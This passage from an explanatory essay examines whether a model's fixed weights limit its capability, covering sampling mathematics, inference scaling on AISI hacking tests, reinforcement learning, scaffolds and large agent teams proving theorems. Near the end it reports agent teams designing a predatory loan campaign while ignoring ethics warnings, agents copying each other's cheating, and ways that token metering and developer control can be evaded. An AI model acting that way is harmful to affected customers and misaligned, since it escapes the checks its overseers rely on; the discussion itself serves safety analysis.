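Byrnes supported his view partly by observing that language models had not given mathematicians useful new concepts. AI has since produced far stronger mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). These results rule out any simple view that a language model can only repeat what people already know.

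The proof doesn't settle the argument about concepts. The model's training data presumably included most of modern number theory, so the proof might combine existing ideas in a new way, and Byrnes has always accepted that models can do that. A mathematician also guided the approach, and a computer program can check every step of a formal proof, which gives a system a reliable error signal that most fields lack. Byrnes made this last point when a reader cited an earlier AI mathematics system against him.

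On the other hand, a long proof contains many intermediate results that were not in any training data. The system must have built on some of its own new results, which is some evidence against Byrnes's stronger claim that models fail when their context is full of complex, connected ideas they never saw in training. But we can't tell from a finished proof whether the developer updated the model's weights on partial results while it was working.

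The linear algebra experiment would be a much better test, but Byrnes said nobody had done it. It would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered data. A cheaper alternative would be to have a model with verifiably unchanged weights develop several layers of new definitions, then check whether it can still use the last layer fluently.

Even if Byrnes is right, his conclusion gives little reassurance to anyone relying on frozen weights for safety. He warns against inferring that language models can't lead to superintelligence, and he expects someone to eventually build systems that update their own weights as they work. The more such learning outperforms notes and long contexts, the stronger the commercial reason for developers to stop freezing the weights.

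## How far can longer reasoning and repeated sampling carry a fixed model?

Developers can get better answers from a model, without changing its weights or giving it new information, by letting it write a longer chain of thought before it answers or by having it answer the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Both methods use more inference compute on the same network. How much they help depends on the task, and developers can calculate some limits of repeated sampling in advance.

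### The chance of at least one success

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 250 attempts have a 92% chance of including a success. A developer who gave the model one try would probably conclude that it can't do the task.

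### How much can picking the best answer change behaviour?

The same formula also gives some support to the safety argument. Suppose a system draws n whole answers and a checker picks one. The system can only output an answer of some particular kind if at least one of the n draws was of that kind. If a single draw is of that kind with probability p, then

$$P(\text{selected answer is of that kind}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

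Selection can therefore make any kind of output at most n times as likely. An output with a probability of one in a million stays below one in a thousand when n is 1,000. This holds whatever the checker prefers, even if it always picks the most harmful answer available. (It is a limit for each selected answer. If people use the system a million times a day, a one-in-a-million output has a 63% chance of appearing on any given day with no selection at all.)

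There is a matching limit on how far selection moves the system's behaviour as a whole. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become and averages this over the new system's answers. Rank the original policy's answers by score, and let v be the share of them that score below a given answer. The best of n answers ranks below v only if all n do, which has probability vⁿ, so its rank has density nvⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

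$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\log\left(n v^{n-1}\right)dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is exact if no two answers have the same score. The proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) imply that it is an upper limit for systems with a discrete set of possible answers, such as language models.

Best-of-n sampling is a mild form of optimization, as measured by its divergence from the model's original output distribution. For n = 1,000 the divergence is 5.9 nats, and each doubling of n adds less than 0.7. Making a one-in-a-million output certain requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, which would take at least 2.7 million draws per answer.

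### Choosing at every step

These limits are much weaker if the system selects while it is still writing the answer. Suppose it builds the answer in T steps, draws n candidates for each step, and keeps the best one before going on. Each selection can make a particular step up to n times as likely, so it can make the whole answer up to

$$n \times n \times \cdots \times n = n^T$$

times as likely. With only two candidates per step, 20 steps already allow a factor of about a million.

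Suppose a solution has six steps, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all six right is one in a million. Drawing ten complete solutions raises the chance that at least one is correct to at most one in 100,000. If a reliable checker instead picks from ten candidates at each step, the chance of success is 65% per step and 7.6% for all six. Both methods generate 60 steps, so they take about the same amount of computation, apart from the checking.

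Attempts that build on feedback aren't independent draws either. If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds, given everything the model has seen by then, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

and nothing in the mathematics keeps the later pᵢ close to the first. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance, and its error message raises every later attempt's chance to 10%. Twenty attempts then succeed 87% of the time, compared with 18% for twenty independent ones. Feedback can also fail to help, as Kwon and colleagues found.

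Sampling a model n times raises the chance of getting a particular answer by at most a factor of n. This limit doesn't apply to lengthening a chain of thought, which is a single sample. Written steps allow more sequential computation than the model's layers do, so an answer that the model would almost never give immediately may become its most likely answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Repeated sampling and the need for a checker

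*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how the share of problems solved by at least one attempt grows with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The smallest models sometimes gained the most. One of them solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000.

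If every issue in SWE-bench Lite had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. The share solved rose much more slowly because the issues differed greatly in difficulty. A success rate averaged over many tasks therefore can't be used as p in the formula, which applies to each task separately. Sampling also can't help where p is practically zero. A family of eight models trained on less code solved none of the contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

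In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt was correct. To benefit in practice, the system also has to identify the correct attempt. Software tests and proof checkers can do this automatically, although Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code.

On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the system had to pick one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, its accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because wrong answers outnumber it. The system was limited by its ability to recognize good answers, and somebody could later remove that limit by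 adding a better checker without changing the weights.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that matching the method to the difficulty of each question made the extra compute over four times as efficient as taking the best of n answers. With the same total computation, a small model could outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems where the small model already had some success. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reported that a model with 1 billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a standard mathematics test. The best method depended heavily on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem.

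### Success against token budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extends these measurements to agents that work on one task for millions of tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 to use much more inference compute than usual. The models could summarize their earlier work when the context filled up and submit an answer up to 999 times.

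| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
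| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the sample had only 12 problems, so each one is worth over 8 points.

McFadyen and colleagues consider a model's score flat if, at the rate of improvement near the largest budget, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. By this standard, all six models in the main experiment were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, but their HealthBench scores flattened within the usual 16,000. On a set of hacking exercises, four of these models and six others were still improving at 50 million tokens.

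AISI has also published results for hacking tasks as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Testers using the smaller budget would have underestimated the horizon of the same weights by a factor of about seven.

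Large token budgets can be inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of tasks were solved only after between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

In a separate experiment, AISI had seven models attack simulated computer networks. Increasing the tokens used from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. This required no particular skill from the person running the model.

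### More effort, or just enough time to finish?

Some of these gains come from giving the model enough compute to finish the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs. Models are taking on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

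In AISI's data on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long one took millions. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

This makes the extra capability easier to explain, since a person doesn't gain a new skill by being allowed to finish an exam. But a failed test still doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, because a model that ran out of tokens halfway through an attack may already have had all the skills it needed.

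### Where the curves flatten

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has found cases where the limits are further away than its researchers expected. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by joelbkr, describes early tests on a set of machine-learning research tasks. The researchers thought the models were so clumsy that performance would soon level off with more attempts, but it kept rising. Individual runs typically did level off, but repeated attempts still helped because an agent could see its score on most of these tasks while it worked, so a simple program could run several attempts and keep the best. The post also says METR doesn't yet know the limits of using more tokens.

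*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the main case for expecting firm limits. Ruiloba Portilla compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens models used and found diminishing returns in every period, followed by plateaus. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. To reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many, although the post gives a factor of about 25. Jones found a similar factor of 15 in the game Hex.

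However, most of Ruiloba Portilla's curves join the scores of different models, so they don't show what happens when one model gets a larger budget. Several of his benchmarks also consist of short-answer questions, which give a model little to test or correct along the way. AISI's hacking and command-line tasks, by contrast, let an agent run a command, see it fail and try something else. His conclusion that no model improves without limit is compatible with AISI's results, because even the steepest AISI curves rise only with the logarithm of the budget.

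In the newer experiments too, the value of a checker depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task in two ways, telling the model either whether each submission was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with the correctness signal and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with the signal and 12.7 without it, a much smaller difference, presumably because an agent can run the code and find many errors for itself.

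Even the lower figures somewhat overstate performance, because they count any correct submission. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. With a faulty checker, more attempts can make results worse, as extra optimization did for some of Marino and colleagues' simulated robots.

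Splitting a budget into ten independent runs, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. It added only 2.8 points on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did better with one long run than with ten short ones. In all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from separate runs. The best-of-n limits cover independent whole answers. They don't cover long runs, in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones, and the newest models use extra compute best in those runs.

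### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers can also use sampling to study where a model's abilities come from. A base model, trained only to predict text, does much better on its first try after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what the base model did only occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The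 researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions more common but slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions expanded that range.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model they examined stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But guessing can't explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. Their base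 models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck.

Another objection is that the training was too short and too narrow. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL project, which trained a model for much longer, found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), prolonged training across several subjects raised a small model's results by 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% in mathematics. These gains show that longer training is useful, but we can't tell from average scores whether the model gained a new ability or became reliable at an old one.

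Controlled experiments have made more progress. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work in which a model learned individual functions, such as f and g, but never saw them combined. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), and the skill carried over to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports the same dependence on component skills. The trained model kept its lead up to k = 512 when the starting model had those skills, but the starting model caught up by k = 32 when it lacked them.

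Both sides can be partly right. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about six times in a million attempts. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 90% raises the overall rate to 35%. The base model could already do each step, but a thousand samples from it would almost certainly contain no solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and counts the result as a new capability.

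Qu proposes measuring two things before training: how often the base model produces a complete solution, and how well it performs each component on its own. If both are high, training strengthens an ability the model already has. If only the components are present, training may combine them, but it needs some successes to reward. In Qu's tests, small models that had mastered every component still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution, and a modest number of worked examples combining the components was enough for them to start improving. If the components are missing too, the model has to learn them through other training.

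### What the dispute means for "fixed at training"

If Yue and colleagues are right, most of a model's reasoning ability is in its weights before reinforcement learning begins. Capability could still be fixed at training time, but the fixed level would be what the model can do in hundreds of attempts, far above what a one-attempt test measures. Anyone with a good way to check answers could reach much of that level without further training.

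If ProRL is right, reinforcement learning can move the limit itself. This alone doesn't contradict the safety argument for a model whose weights are frozen after that training, since they are still fixed at training time. But tests run before the additional training are weaker evidence about the model after it. The result also matters for models with public weights, because other people can continue training them.

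### Long reasoning as a trained skill

A model doesn't automatically benefit from being allowed to reason for longer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 120 competition mathematics problems to a base model with 4 billion weights and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On a single attempt, the trained version solved 19.3% and the base model solved 10.0%. With 256 attempts the two were level, at 61.4% and 61.6%, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

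The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution, often before checking its work, while the base model hardly ever wrote it. The researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where the trained model often would, and its success rate fell to 4.5%. When another rule inserted the word more freely, all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong. Interrupting in the wrong place can disrupt reasoning that was going well.

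They then let the base model write almost everything, replacing its token only where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. The average solution also grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. With 256 attempts, this combination solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model did on its own.

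The base model could already write nearly all of a good solution, but it rarely wrote the right thing at the few decisive points. Much of what training added was therefore a higher chance of writing the right thing at those points. Power sampling, which concentrates the base model's output on its own most probable solutions, brought no consistent gain on the competition problems.

The same kind of skill seems to separate older agents from newer ones. AISI found that before November 2025 many models soon stopped benefiting from a larger token budget, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from errors. More recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. This skill is in the weights at release, which is consistent with the safety argument, but how much a model achieves with it depends on how many tokens it is later given. METR (2026) points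 out that evaluators often report the score at which a model levels off as its budget grows, and that this score isn't well defined if the model never levels off.

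## What do tools, supporting software and teams of agents add?

A language model on its own can only write text. It needs a scaffold to run a program, look something up or keep notes from one week to the next. A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with, and almost every AI agent has one. With a suitable scaffold, an amortized model becomes part of a hybrid system, like the networks in AlphaGo, but the system can search over programs or proofs instead of moves on a board.

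### How the loop works

A typical loop has four steps:

1. The model proposes something, such as a piece of code.
2. The scaffold runs it.
3. A test or scoring program measures the result.
4. The scaffold adds the attempt and its score to the model's context, and the model writes a revised version.

Let H be the record of attempts so far, y the model's latest proposal and U the score. Round t of the loop is then

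$$y_t \sim f_\varphi(\,\cdot \mid \text{task}, H_t), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t \cup \{(y_t,\, U(y_t))\}$$

The weights φ are the same in every round, so every proposal comes from the same learned function, and only the record of attempts grows. Amos defined a fully amortized model as one that does not access the objective. The scaffold provides that access by reporting a score after each attempt, so the complete system is no longer fully amortized.

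### Letting another program do the search

A model that can run code can do direct optimization more easily, because it can write a search program and use the result. Suppose a van has to leave a depot, visit 12 towns and return by the shortest route. There are about 240 million possible round trips. A model that answers without running code will probably give a sensible route that isn't the shortest. If it writes a short program to measure every route, the program will find the shortest one in a few minutes at most.

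This gets around the third step of the safety argument, which is that learned functions don't generalize accurately far from their training data. The model only has to write a simple loop, and its training data contain a huge number of them. The program then computes an answer that may appear nowhere in the data.

For harder problems, the model can call an existing solver. A language model that plays chess badly could send each position to Stockfish and play at Stockfish's strength. Stockfish arguably deserves the credit for this, since anyone can use it without a language model. The language model contributes more on most practical problems, which are described in a few paragraphs of prose, whereas chess already has its rules and objective in code. Turning that prose into variables, constraints and a score used to take a specialist, and a language model can now do much of that work.

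The translation also determines what the solver optimizes. If the model leaves out the requirement that drivers take rest breaks, the solver will return the shortest timetable, with no breaks in it. Millidge's concern about direct optimizers applies to the solver, because no training keeps its answers close to what people normally do.

### Millidge's natural language computer

Millidge himself compared a scaffolded language model to a computer in 2023, a few months after his post on amortization. The model is the processor, the context is the working memory, a searchable store of text is the disk, and tools are the peripherals. The scaffold is the program that controls what text goes to the model and what happens to the reply.

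In this picture, a model's weights are fixed like a processor's circuits. The circuits limit how fast the computer runs, but they can't be used to predict what software people will write for it. Millidge expected scaffolds to be much cheaper to produce than models and to improve faster, with many people working on them. He also thought that the first stage of training settled much of a model's behaviour and performance, which is more favourable to the safety argument.

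He saw one large difference from ordinary computers in that a processor almost never makes a mistake, while a language model often does. If a task needs 100 model calls and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.6%, assuming nothing catches the errors. At 99% per call the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A scaffold that is useless with one model can therefore work well with a slightly better one, and a scaffold that catches errors can have a similar effect to using a better model.

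### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a well-documented example of a loop that proposes, scores and revises. It works on problems where a program can score the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a follow-up paper, compares the process to natural selection, in which the language model supplies mutations and the scoring program tests their fitness.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's workflow. A person supplies instructions, initial code and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve puts selected earlier programs from its database into a prompt, and the language model writes changes to the code. The system then compiles and scores the new programs, and adds only the correct, high-ranking ones to the database for later rounds.

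An early success can turn out to be a dead end, so AlphaEvolve doesn't keep only the best program. It can divide its programs into "islands" that develop mostly separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type, so that a promising short program survives even when a longer one scores higher.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve improved a search program, which then found the new method by numerical optimization. Direct optimization therefore took place at two levels, and neither involved changing the language models' weights.

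DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth. A scheduling rule it found recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the family of models it runs on, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

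DeepMind tested how much the loop contributed by running a version that gave the models the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes. This version did worse on both problems used for the comparison. Because the underlying models were the same, this is good evidence that the scaffold adds something beyond repeated sampling.

Some of the credit belongs to the people who set up the problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months on this, because they had to see what AlphaEvolve produced before they noticed constraints they had not thought to write down. A weak evaluator gives high scores to programs that don't solve the problem, so much of the work is fixing such flaws in the evaluator.

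Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source scaffold that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and its tests included models with public weights. Google has since moved towards teams of agents that criticize each other's work over hours or days. In August 2026, Google (2026) announced that one such team had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including a conjecture of Donald Knuth's. The team used Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models. The announcement doesn't compare the team with a single copy of the same model, so it doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

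### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. If P(C) is a model's score after training with compute C, and P⁺(C) is its score with some enhancement added, the compute-equivalent gain is the number k for which

$$P(kC) = P^{+}(C)$$

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points to a benchmark score, and a scaffold adds 14 points. The scaffold then raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(14/20), or about five.

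Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 5 would, and some by more than 20. These estimates are out of date because they describe the models of 2023, and they rest on published results instead of new experiments. They also cover more than scaffolding, since the survey included further training that changes the weights, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. That training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

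Not every tool's benefit can be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute. A web browser lets a model look up events that happened after its training data were collected, and no amount of training compute would supply that information.

### The same model alone and in a team

Newer figures from Anthropic, compiled by R&D World (2026), directly compare single agents with teams on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%. Using a team therefore reduced failures by 44% for the stronger model and 27% for the weaker one.

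In an earlier comparison with a more dramatic result, Anthropic's June 2025 research assistant did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test. The assistant had a lead agent that sent out several helpers. However, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that this team of agents used 3.75 times as many tokens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, token use accounted for about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's tests. Switching to a newer model also improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

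Much of a team's advantage therefore comes from using more inference compute. The scaffold still matters because it lets a team divide a long search among many contexts, whereas a single agent has only one.

Adding agents doesn't always help. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* compares 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. A single agent's performance on the same task best predicted whether a team would help. Above a certain level of that performance, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. This rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of further tests on software and command-line tasks. The rule offers little reassurance about very hard problems, because a single agent performs poorly on those by definition.

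The quality of the supporting software can matter more than the number of agents. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave two generations of its agent-team software the job of rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet, the source code or the tests. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that every configuration of the new software passed all the tests, while the old software got bogged down in conflicts between agents editing the same code. Cursor found that an agent in such a conflict usually overwrites the other's change or abandons its own. The new software hands each conflict to a neutral agent and gives all agents a shared file of lessons learned.

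In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 in model use. The compiler ran to 100,000 lines and could build the Linux operating system kernel. Carlini didn't have a single agent attempt the same job for comparison, so the project doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed.

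### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The largest teams so far have worked on mathematics:

| Project (2026) | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, new proof | about 10,000 | 88 hours | about 130 billion |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first computer-checked proof | dozens | 11 days | about 6 billion |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion |

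The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time, which solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents that worked on it could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

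A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems and gave them this solution. The staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to summarize each group's most useful ideas for the others. The group that found the proof had received one of these summaries.

The 10,000 agents wrote an average of about 13 million tokens each, which is within the range of budgets that AISI gave its agents. Their combined output was unusually large, and one agent writing at the same average speed would need about a century to match it.

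This case is weak evidence about frozen weights. OpenAI was still training the model during the project and switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* says that OpenAI also sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach goals together, so some of the skill at teamwork was probably in the weights. The proof shows what the whole system could do with help from OpenAI's staff, but not how much the scaffold contributed.

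The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof follows a similar approach to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the mathematicians' work before its release.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents had to rewrite a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

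Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* comes closer than OpenAI's account to comparing scaffolds. In the first attempts, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University's DAPLab. Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which others, so an agent can see what to prove next. It also describes each theorem in plain language, so agents can find and reuse each other's results. The platform splits a large project into smaller proofs that people and agents can work on in parallel (DAPLab, 2026).

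If the weights were the same before and after the switch, new software turned failure into success, which is capability growth as defined earlier. Anthropic doesn't say whether they were the same, or whether anyone updated the model during the 11 days. The early attempts also supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. Anthropic reports no attempt by a single agent, so we can't separate the effect of the platform from the effect of having dozens of agents.

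For the second run, in November, Anthropic left out the special platform. iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave 1,000 agents, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, only ordinary programming tools, a shared database and Git, which tracks changes to code. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up five database tables for assigning work, publishing plans, sharing notes, and recording subtasks and finished results.

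The lead agent began by spreading its helpers evenly over 60 statements that needed proofs. After about 27 minutes, it postponed the 47 that the helpers judged too hard and moved nearly all the helpers to 10 easier ones, which took about 70 minutes. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. About 750 helpers split it into 2,418 subtasks, some nested ten levels deep, and completed it in the 29th hour.

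The second proof was a seventh as long as the first and took a third as many tokens. But the model was newer, and the agents started with 47 proved results from the earlier work and a list of the intermediate steps, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction came from better organization. iXBT doesn't mention any single-agent run or say whether the weights stayed fixed. Still, the run shows that a capable model can build much of its own scaffold from common tools, which makes it harder to treat scaffolding as a separate product that a developer can withhold.

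### Teams can behave differently from their members

Scaffolds can also change how a system behaves. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports a study by Anthropic and MATS, an AI safety research programme. The study compared single agents with teams on 12 simulated business and software tasks. The teams did better on the commercial goal in every task and worse on ethics.

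In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because it considered this predatory lending, and scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 and 0.35. Agents with narrow jobs, such as calculating projections, didn't consider the problem as a whole, and they ignored messages from agents that raised ethical concerns. (Agents can also copy each other's cheating.)

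A developer who tested only the single agent would have seen it refuse, so these results are relevant to the argument's claims about both extreme behaviour and capability. But the ethical gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agents, than with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

### Can developers control what scaffolds add?

People who defend the safety argument can accept most of this and reply that scaffolds are easier to control than weights. A scaffold is ordinary software, so engineers can read it, and they can also read most of the messages between agents. A company that sells access to a model can count the tokens each customer uses, set limits and cut people off. The biggest projects are also easy to notice. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes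 proof in the "millions of dollars". The first Fermat run was much smaller, but its dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Scaffolds also add little to a weak model, because errors accumulate over a long chain of calls. When Anthropic had teams of agents build video games for 12 hours, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell as the teams grew from 10 agents to 80, with a steep drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Assigning the agents roles, or putting one in charge as chief executive, made little difference, and the games were bad. Infobae describes a study from Emory and Stanford in which teams did worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns customers that people often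 use teams where a single agent would do better.

These are good reasons to think that the model limits what a scaffold can achieve, but they don't show that a developer knows the limit at release. The developer can test the model only in scaffolds that already exist, and users go on building new ones after release. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that enhancements would be hard to govern because so many people can develop them.

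Metering works best against a single large customer. In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. The company selling access could mistake a project like this for three unrelated customers. If a model's weights are public, its developer can't meter its use, because people run the model on their own computers.

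Large runs may also become affordable to more people as companies install more and faster AI chips. If the world's capacity to run agents grew fourfold each year, for example, it would grow tenfold in about 20 months. More users would probably share that capacity, so an individual's budget might not grow as fast. But a scaffold that almost no one can afford when a model comes out may become affordable to many users while people are still using the same weights.

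## Does a trained policy keep behaving as it did in training?

Extra compute and better scaffolds affect how much a fixed model can do. Step 3 of the safety argument is also about how the model behaves, since poor generalization is supposed to keep its behaviour close to what its developers have already seen.

In an unfamiliar situation, a policy can lose its skill, as the chess network did on boards full of knights. Incompetence can cause accidents, but it also limits how much harm the system can do. The policy can also keep its skill but lose the aim or restraint that training seemed to give it, so poor generalization is reassuring only if the skill fails too.

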